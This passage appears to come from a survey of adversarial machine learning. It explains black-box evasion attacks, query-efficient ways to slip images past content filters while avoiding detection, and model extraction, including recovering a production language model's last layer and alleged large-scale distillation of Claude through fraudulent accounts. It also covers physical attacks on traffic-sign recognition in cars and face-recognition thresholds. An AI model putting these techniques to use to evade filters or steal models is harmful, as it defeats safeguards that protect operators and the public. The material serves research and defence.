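| MetaMind | Neural network, starting from 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, starting from 100 MNIST digits | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression, starting from 100 MNIST digits | 800 | 88.94% |

The substitute doesn't have to be good at the task. The one whose training began with trackpad drawings recognised only 67% of ordinary test digits, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's model. Even so, the examples it produced fooled MetaMind's model nearly four times out of five.

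The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The images were small greyscale digits, the perturbation budget of ε = 0.3 allowed visible changes, and any wrong label counted as a success. The researchers had the services train the target models for their own accounts, so they didn't attack Amazon's or Google's own products. But the targets were still a fair test of whether secrecy protects a model, because the researchers didn't know the design of MetaMind's network and never found out what type of model Google had trained.

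Papernot and colleagues also found a weakness in defences that hide the gradient. They trained a network on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 10.12% of images using the network's own gradients and on 38.54% using those of a substitute network. The attacker with less knowledge did better because the training had flattened the network's gradients near the training images without removing the mistakes further out, an effect they call gradient masking. Training with ε = 0.3 reduced both success rates to about 1%.

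A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), measured how well examples transfer between different kinds of model. Of the digits altered to fool a logistic regression, 91.43% also fooled a support vector machine, and 87.42% fooled a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests and has no gradient to attack. The deep network was the hardest to fool with examples made for other kinds of model, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of them, so it helps an attacker to guess the target's type correctly.

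Transfer is less dependable on photographs, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. An attacker who trains on her own data "relies somewhat on luck", according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite an attack on the image service Clarifai by Liu and colleagues, who made their examples on several ImageNet networks without querying Clarifai while preparing them. Only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. This might be enough for an attacker with many images. If each had an independent 18% chance, ten of them would give her an 86% chance of at least one success. An attacker who needs one specific image misclassified needs a more reliable method.

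### Measuring the gradient from outside

If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can do without a substitute and measure the target's gradient directly. She raises one pixel value slightly and queries the model, then lowers it by the same amount and queries again. The slope for that value is

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where f is the attacker's loss, computed from the scores, eᵢ picks out value number i, and h is a small constant. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, put this estimate into Carlini and Wagner's attack in place of the true gradient.

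The drawback is the number of queries. A 299 × 299 colour image has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. At two queries per value, a single gradient estimate takes 536,406 queries, and a hundred steps would take more than 53 million.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries in several ways. Their attack estimates the slope for only 128 values at a time, updates those, and then moves on to others. On large images, it first searches for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 colour pixels (3,072 values) and stretches it over the whole picture. If progress stalls, it switches to a finer pattern. It also concentrates on regions where earlier changes were largest, which tend to lie near the main object.

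Ilyas and colleagues saved far more by no longer measuring values one by one. Their method adds random noise to the whole image and checks how the score for the wanted label changes:

g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σ uᵢ·[P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)].

Each uᵢ is a random pattern covering every pixel, σ is the strength of the noise, n is the number of patterns, and P is the score. The estimate moves towards patterns that raise the score and away from those that lower it. With about 50 noisy copies the estimate is crude, but projected gradient descent uses only its signs and can make progress with a rough direction.

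They tested the method on an ImageNet classifier, choosing a wrong label at random for each picture and allowing ε = 0.05. The last column below uses the lowest price Ilyas and colleagues give for Clarifai's image filter, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, and ignores its free allowance.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
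| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the attacker can see only the top score, the attack starts from a photograph of the target class, because the model's output for the original picture doesn't include the target label. The attack then gradually brings the photograph closer to the original while keeping the target label on top. When the attacker sees no scores at all, she estimates them by adding random noise to the current image many times and recording how often the model still returns the target label. These repeated queries explain most of the jump to 2.7 million queries.

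Ilyas and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returns an incomplete list of labels with scores that aren't probabilities. They produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. Unlike the Google model in the 2016 experiments, this was a finished product that Google had trained on its own data. The demonstration used only one photograph, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate for the service, and its perturbation limit of ε = 0.1 was twice that of the main experiments.

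### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge developed the Boundary Attack at about the same time for targets that return only a label. It starts with any image that already has a wrong label. It then takes small random steps, keeping those that stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and moves towards the original picture until the two look alike. The method is simple and needs no gradient, but it took over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023).

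Later attacks get more information from each label. HopSkipJump finds a point on the boundary by binary search between a correctly labelled image and a misclassified one. It then takes random steps from that point, reverses the sign of those that don't land on the misclassified side, and averages them all to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. RayS is limited to changes that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It flips the direction for a rectangular block of pixels, uses one query to check whether the boundary is now closer, and keeps the flip if it is.

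Debenedetti and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and RayS on an ImageNet classifier. HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries to reduce the change to 8/255 per pixel value, and RayS needed 328. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) report that SurFree, another label-only method, can succeed with 500 queries or fewer. Some attacks that use scores have also dropped gradient estimation. Square Attack, for instance, adds coloured squares at random places and keeps the ones that increase the model's error.

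The number of queries fell from millions to hundreds partly because the task changed. The 2.7 million queries were used to produce a specific wrong label, while in these tests RayS and HopSkipJump needed only to produce any wrong label, which is much easier. The fair comparison is with the Boundary Attack's 100,000 queries, and the improvement over that figure is still large.

### The price of getting caught

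Even a few hundred queries may be too many if the target is a filter. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that someone trying to upload a banned image has to send the filter many versions that it recognises as banned. An ordinary query costs almost nothing, but a flagged one can get an account suspended. They therefore propose measuring an attack by

cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter catches, and c_flagged is much larger than c₀. In their ImageNet tests, they counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave it the original label. By this measure, at least half of the queries in every attack they tested were flagged. For RayS it was 244 out of 328.

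The remedy comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. To locate the boundary to within one part in a thousand, binary search takes about ten queries, and on average half of them are flagged. Moving up from the safe side in small steps may take a thousand queries, but only the last is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can take up to about 32 large steps, then up to 32 small ones from the last unflagged point, with at most two flagged queries.

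This reduced the flagged queries of RayS by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 but required 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. The trade-off was worse for attacks that limit the L₂ length of the change. The stealthiest of these cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries.

They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The detector was much harder to fool than the research models, probably because it accepts only ordinary 8-bit images, so an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes. The stealthy version of RayS needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable, and the original needed 172. The detector's operator charged the same for every query and didn't penalise any, but a website that closed accounts after five flagged uploads would force an attacker using the stealthy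 version to go through about 16 accounts for each image.

To get around monitoring, several colluding users could share the queries, as Papernot and colleagues suggested, or an attacker can use a substitute model and make most of her failed attempts on her own computer. But the published query counts come mainly from targets that never react, so they make these attacks look easier than they would be against a monitored service.

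Suya and colleagues reviewed the black-box literature and found wider problems. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, these include favourable choices of threat model and failure to test against strong enough adversaries. Suya and colleagues also added substitute models to an attack that another paper had reported as the weaker one, and overturned that paper's claim. Differences of a few hundred queries between published attacks may therefore reflect the setup more than the method.

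### Copying the model

A substitute model used for evasion only needs to make mistakes similar to the target's, but an attacker can sometimes recover the target itself. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues showed that when a service returns precise confidence scores, an attacker can use them to reconstruct the whole model.

Take a logistic regression with two inputs. It computes the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion, because the sum equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The attacker sends three queries:

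| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker now has every parameter, so her copy will agree with the original on all inputs. A model of this kind with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, which she can find with d + 1 queries, so a two-class model of MNIST digits would take 785. Rounding the scores gives only limited protection. If the service rounded them to two decimals, she would still calculate weights of about 1.95 and −0.98.

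Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of equation solving against models hosted by Amazon, and a different method against decision trees hosted by BigML. Each leaf of a tree tends to return a distinctive confidence value, so an attacker can tell when changing the input has moved it to another leaf, and work out the tests that separate the two leaves. Neural networks need many more queries because their equations have no simple solution.

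The obvious countermeasure is to return only labels, but extraction is still possible with more queries. In the example, an attacker can search for points where the label flips, as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters. With enough of these points, she can recover the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, but not how quickly the probability changes on either side of it. This copy is enough to plan an evasion attack. It also lets her avoid the fee for each prediction, which is how the services made their money.

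### Learning about the people in the data

A model's answers can also reveal private facts. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014 with a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's age, height, weight, genes and similar information. Their attacker knows a patient's dose and basic details and wants to learn the patient's genes. She runs the model with each possible genetic variant and sees which one best predicts the dose. If the model predicts 5 mg for variant A and 3 mg for variant B, and the patient takes 3.2 mg, B is the better guess unless it is very rare.

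The attack worked better than guessing from how common each variant is. Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated random noise so that no one person's record affects the model much. In simulated treatment, enough noise to stop the attack would have raised patients' risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

A 2015 attack applied inversion to face recognition. The attacker starts with a blank image and follows the gradient to increase the model's confidence that the image shows a particular named person. The result is a blurry face, which the most skilled crowd workers in the study could use to pick the right person from a line-up about 95% of the time.

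Inversion recovers what a model associates with a label, so the result is close to a portrait only if all the training pictures under that label show one person. For a label such as "dog" it would give an average dog. If a gene affects the right dose of warfarin, any accurate model will reflect that, so the warfarin attack works whether or not the patient was in the training data. It is debatable whether this is a leak from the model or just a consequence of medical knowledge.

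In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was used to train the model. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data had the same disease. Shokri and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used the fact that models are often more confident about examples in their training data. A model's average confidence might be 0.99 on its training records and 0.80 on similar new ones.

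An attacker can use a model's answers to infer whether a record was in its training data. She first trains "shadow models", which imitate the target, on data she controls. Because she knows which records went into each shadow model, she can train another classifier to distinguish answers about training records from answers about other records. She then applies this classifier to the target's answers. On models trained on shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

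That baseline assumes that half of the candidates are members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were members, an attack that was 74% accurate on both members and outsiders would flag 74 members and 2,574 outsiders, so fewer than 3% of the candidates it flagged would be members. At 94% accuracy, about 14% would be. The attack shows that these models leaked information about their training data, but an attacker who wanted to identify a particular person would need much stronger evidence.

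### One layer of a commercial language model

The extraction attacks of 2016 worked best on small models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered exact information about much larger ones. A language model chooses its next word, or piece of a word, by scoring each of the tens of thousands of entries in its vocabulary. Its last layer computes these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state, by a matrix.

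If a model's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, every list of scores it outputs is a mixture of the same 2,048 basic patterns, even if the list has 50,000 entries. An attacker collects the scores for several thousand different prompts and counts how many of the lists are linearly independent. The count stops rising at 2,048, which is the width of the model. The patterns also give her the matrix that converts the hidden state into scores, up to a change of coordinates that she can't determine from the scores.

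The services returned only the top few scores, but let customers raise the score of chosen words. Carlini and colleagues used this option to move each word in turn into the top few, then subtracted the increase to get its original score. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them.

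The last layer is a small part of a language model, and nobody could run a copy of the model from that layer alone. The attack doesn't extend to earlier layers, whose outputs customers never see. But it showed that options meant as conveniences can expose exact parameters that the system's owner treats as secret.

### Accusations of copying on a large scale

A competitor who can copy what a model does has little use for its exact parameters. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling someone else's model without permission is a form of model extraction. It resembles Papernot and colleagues' substitute training, except that the attacker trains the substitute on text instead of digit labels and wants it to be good at the task.

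In 2026 several American companies said that others were copying their models by querying them. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports Google's claim that one campaign sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese firms were using intermediaries to get around access restrictions and had moved on from collecting models' written reasoning to more elaborate training methods.

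The most detailed accusation came eleven days later. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not stand out on its own. Citing the same statement, Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* reports that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make useful training data. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation in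 June, about 28 million responses, against operators it linked to Alibaba.

All of these remain allegations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from industry partners. That is a reasonable basis for an investigation, but the records belong to Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can't easily check them. The companies making the accusations also compete with the accused and want governments to act. Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the American firms of training on others' data without permission.

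Even if the counts and names are right, they don't show how much the copying helped. Only the accused companies could measure that, by comparing a model trained with the harvested answers to one trained without them. The scale is at least plausible. Anthropic says it found queries shared among many accounts, as Papernot and colleagues imagined in 2016.

There is even less public evidence on defences. Zhang quotes another review whose writers were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model extraction, and suggests that companies may keep theirs secret. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, claims that new methods have reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%, and calls the evidence early. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes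 the safeguards as restricting access to Claude's reasoning and gives the reduction as 10 to 100 times, which is equivalent. Withholding the reasoning, like withholding confidence scores, means that a copier learns less from each answer. The reported drop covers only the harvesting that Anthropic can detect, which would not include harvesting by distillers who have learned to look like ordinary customers.

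## Do the attacks work on printed and physical objects?

The image attacks described so far passed an altered file straight to the model. A car takes its own pictures, so an attacker can only change what is in front of the camera. The change then has to work despite the effects of printing, distance, angle, lighting and sensor noise. A perturbation of a few brightness levels per pixel seemed unlikely to survive these effects, and for several years researchers disagreed about whether any attack would.

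### Photographs of printouts

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a classifier whose parameters they knew. They did nothing to help the alterations survive printing and photographing. They printed each altered image beside its original on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on in ordinary indoor light. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures before returning them to the classifier.

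They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labelled correctly again after the images were printed and photographed. They compared the fast gradient sign method with two versions that repeat it in small steps. The basic version only pushes the image away from its correct label, while the other pushes it towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images.

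| Largest change per pixel value (out of 255) | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

With the largest perturbation, seven in eight of the fast gradient sign examples that fooled the classifier as digital images still fooled it after being printed and photographed. The classifier correctly labeled 36.4% of all the photographed adversarial images, compared with 79.8% of the clean ones printed beside them.

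The fast gradient sign method, the crudest attack, worked best after printing, although it had been the weakest on a computer. Before printing, it had left the classifier with 36.3% accuracy at the largest budget, compared with 1% for the least likely label attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on finer patterns, which a camera loses more easily. In simulations, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could stop 80% to 90% of the iterative ones from fooling the classifier.

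*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the 2016 experiment with six images and a newer phone, and even the fast gradient sign examples did not survive printing. Attacks that accounted for printing and photography in their loss survived, and in many cases reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. The 2016 survival rates may therefore have depended partly on the equipment. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also concluded that the printed examples seemed to work only in limited settings, such as with the page directly in front of the camera.

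### The objection from distance

A car approaching a sign photographs it many times, from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation would defeat the attacks. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector. A classifier gives a whole image one label, whereas a detector has to find each object in the image, draw a box around it and label it.

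Lu and colleagues altered the pixel values in photographs of stop signs by up to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255, printed the photographs on A4 paper, and photographed the printouts from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 29% of the signs altered with an iterative attack and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. They also fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They concluded that a majority vote over the frames would keep a car safe.

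The printout test was weaker than it looks, because at 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the *unaltered* signs, leaving few for the attack to hide. The researchers also admit that much of their attack was aimed at outputs unrelated to stop signs. One result went the other way, with signs altered to fool a separate classifier with the fast gradient sign method being harder to detect from 1.5 metres than from 0.5, probably because the pattern was coarser. Each pattern seemed to have a distance at which it worked best. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most positions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might prove to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

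### Averaging over viewpoints

An answer first appeared later the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which looks for the change with the best average result over many simulated views:

maximise E[log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original and x′ is the altered version. The transformation t is a random combination of effects such as rotation, scaling, lighting and camera noise, and E is the average over these transformations. P is the probability that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, d is the visible difference between the two versions, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the program draws a new batch of random transformations, applies them to x′, computes the gradient through each one, and moves x′ in the average direction.

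Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from nearby, but only 0.01 from a middle distance and from far away. Another gives it 0.6 at all three distances. The average log probabilities are −3.07 and −0.51, so the method ranks the second pattern higher. A pattern that works from only one distance scores badly because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number.

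For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. For a fixed viewpoint, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the surface plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also simulated the colour errors of 3D printers, which were large.

Researchers printed a turtle and a baseball, each altered to make a classifier give it a randomly chosen label, and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The turtle's target label was "rifle", and Inception v3 gave it that label in 82 photographs, another wrong label in 16 and the correct one in 2. The baseball's target was "espresso", and the model gave it that label in 59 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the correct one in 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the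 turtle. The model had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

This largely answers Lu and colleagues' question for a classifier whose parameters the attacker knows. However, a wider range of views generally requires a larger change, and some of the altered objects looked visibly odd. The simulated views also covered every rotation, but the farthest view was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, compared with eight times for a car that drives from 40 feet to 5 feet from a sign.

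### Stickers that make no attempt to hide

If a change must be large enough for a camera to pick up, an attacker may do better not to hide it. Sharif and colleagues had already made large changes to the frames of a pair of glasses to fool face recognition. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the limit on visibility and designed a brightly patterned sticker that an attacker places next to an object without altering the object.

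They used expectation over transformation, but also averaged over different photographs and sticker positions, so the patch works in scenes its designer has never seen. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well.

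Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way classifiers learn. A training photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real toaster. If they are right, an object detector should report a toaster and still find the banana.

Patches make a perturbation budget a much less useful description of what attackers can do. Training a network to resist small changes to every pixel does not protect it against a large change to a few. People will notice the sticker, but many systems run without anyone checking their inputs, and a passer-by might take it for art. The attacker can also share the design as a file for others to print. However, there was little evidence on how well patches worked against unfamiliar systems. When Brown and colleagues tried the patch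 on another developer's phone app, it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### Stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied these ideas to road signs, which an attacker can reach without touching the car. They averaged over both real photographs of a stop sign and simulated distortions, and added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. They used a mask to confine the changes to chosen areas of the sign. To choose these areas, they first let the attack alter the whole sign, favouring changes to few pixels, and noted where the changes clustered. They then placed stickers there, shaped to look like graffiti or abstract art.

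They tested the signs on two classifiers they had built, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for mostly German ones. For the stationary tests, they photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the stop sign as the chosen speed limit.

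| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |
| Graffiti-style lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |

The 100% success rate for stickers comes from 15 photographs, and some of the results were narrow. From five feet away at an angle of 15 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both classifiers, and they cropped the sign out of every picture by hand. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the chosen label on LISA-CNN 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. The drive-by figures measure how a classifier labels hand-cropped images filmed from a car. They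 do not show how a real car would behave, because no one would be there to crop the images.

Lu's group argued this point further in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which used data shared by Eykholt's team. By December, Eykholt's team had extended its method to YOLO. That same month, three of the four researchers who had said there was no need to worry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presented physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another standard detector. The changes to the objects had to be large. Lu and colleagues were surprised that the attack worked at all, because a detector chooses its own box around the sign and places it imprecisely, which should disrupt a carefully aligned pattern.

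*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) partly supported the suggestion that a car could combine evidence from many frames to resist attacks. It found that object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully made ones.

### Tests on production cars

Unlike the experiments above, a 2019 test by researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab attacked the software in a car that people can buy, a Tesla Model S. The car used a camera and a neural network to detect rain, and the researchers made its automatic wipers start in dry weather by showing it a specially prepared image on a screen. More seriously, three small stickers on the road made the steering system follow a lane that didn't exist, towards oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering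 wheel or the brakes.

The security company McAfee published a simpler attack in 2020. Its researchers stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The Mobileye camera in two 2016 Tesla models read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to speed up the car. Mobileye replied that a person might misread the altered sign too. McAfee also tested a newer Mobileye camera, which did not make the mistake, and Tesla's newer cars no longer used Mobileye cameras.

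These tests showed what the car did as well as what label a network produced, so they are more informative about danger than the academic work. But they don't give a success rate, and using tape this way required little of the research on gradients, since anyone might think of making a 3 look more like an 8. The academic paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used computed patterns, prepared without access to the car's model. It reports that they consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving and claims to be the first such success.

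### Why most attacks fail on commercial systems

A test on one car can't show how common the weakness is. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. They prepared each attack on two research models and tried it on stop signs and 25 mph limit signs, using only the signs that each car could recognise. This gave 30 combinations, and they did three test drives for each.

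In 28 of the 30, the car recognised the sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against unfamiliar models. Both successes were against one car's stop sign recognition, and both attacks worked in all three runs. One was the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in the original tests. That car was therefore easier to fool than the research models, although its speed limit recognition resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the maker and agreed not to name the cars.

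They attribute much of the gap to what they call spatial memorization. To test for it, they displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they passed its position.

This changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the approach to the sign into m intervals, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let fᵢ be the chance that the attack works in interval i. Then

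chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m,

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

If an attack works half the time in each of five intervals, its average success rate over frames is 50%, whether it aims to hide a real sign or plant a false one. But the attacker hides the real sign only 3.1% of the time, because the attack must work in all five intervals, and plants the false one 96.9% of the time, because it has to work in only one. Published success rates are usually averages over frames. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of Eykholt and colleagues' method on a model whose parameters the attacker knew, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, largely because the attack rarely worked between 5 and 10 metres from the sign.

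Lu and colleagues were right that many views protect a car, at least from attacks that hide a sign. To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attacker must fool it in nearly all the frames, whereas a majority vote would require fooling it in just over half. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one brief success is enough.

The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled had memory, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Some attacks must have failed simply because they didn't transfer from the research models. The formulas treat the intervals as independent, but an attack that works in one interval probably has a better than average chance in the next, so the true odds of hiding a sign may be higher than the formulas give.

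The test conditions also made it harder for the attacks to succeed. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, a speed at which 50 metres takes about 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph. Suppose a car needs one second to store a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any given second. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the attack would succeed about 10% of the time at the test speed and 66% at 30 mph. The 6.67% may therefore understate the risk in ordinary traffic, although attacks that don't work in any interval would fail at any speed.

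If the analysis is right, attacks that create false signs should work better on commercial cars than attacks that hide real ones. The most recent commercial test, Ma, Wang and colleagues' *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), supports this. They used an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or graffiti but that a recognition system classifies as a stop sign or a speed limit. An attacker could print the patterns on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The team reports a 97% success rate on the production systems of two leading car brands. They credit part of this to the image generator, since older attacks that adjust individual pixels tend to fit the substitute model too closely and transfer badly to other systems.

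The result comes from a preprint that covers two kinds of sign and shares two authors with the study by Wang and colleagues, so it needs an independent test. Much of the other new work still doesn't include tests on cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, placed patches around the edges of signs, but tested them by running research models on photographs of A4 printouts.

A false sign can also be dangerous. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a car on a motorway brakes suddenly because it has detected a 5 km/h limit. Carmakers could require a car to detect a sign for longer before storing it, which would block some false signs but make real ones easier to hide.

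## How have face and fingerprint recognition been fooled?

To fool a face recognition system, an attacker has to change what the camera sees or feed the software other pictures. A successful attacker can unlock someone's phone, open a bank account in another name or evade a watch list. Since 2016, researchers have fooled recognition systems with printed glasses, and with synthetic fingerprints and faces that each match many people. In the best-known fraud, the criminals used videos made from photographs of their victims.

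### Templates, thresholds and false matches

When a user enrols, a biometric system turns an image of her face or finger into a template, a compact description that it stores. Face recognition networks usually output a list of numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Training makes the lists for photographs of the same person more similar and those for different people less similar. Many fingerprint systems record the positions and directions of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. When someone later claims to be the user, the system makes a new template and accepts the claim if the new template is similar enough to the stored one.

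Face recognition systems usually compare templates by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose templates had only two numbers and the user's was (0.6, 0.8). A new photograph of her gives (0.8, 0.6), and the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger's photograph gives (1, 0) and scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts the user and rejects the stranger, but with a threshold of 0.5 it accepts both.

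The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold for a match lowers this rate but also turns away more rightful users. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) estimated that four public face recognition networks would need thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55 for a false match rate of one in a million. The rate covers only zero-effort impostors, the term used in standards for people who simply try their own face, so it doesn't measure how often the system accepts someone who has prepared an attack.

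The false match rate also applies to a single comparison. A phone checks one claimed identity, but a gate that searches a list of N people makes N comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a chance p of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a false match rate of 0.01%, a stranger has a 39% chance of matching somebody on a list of 5,000.

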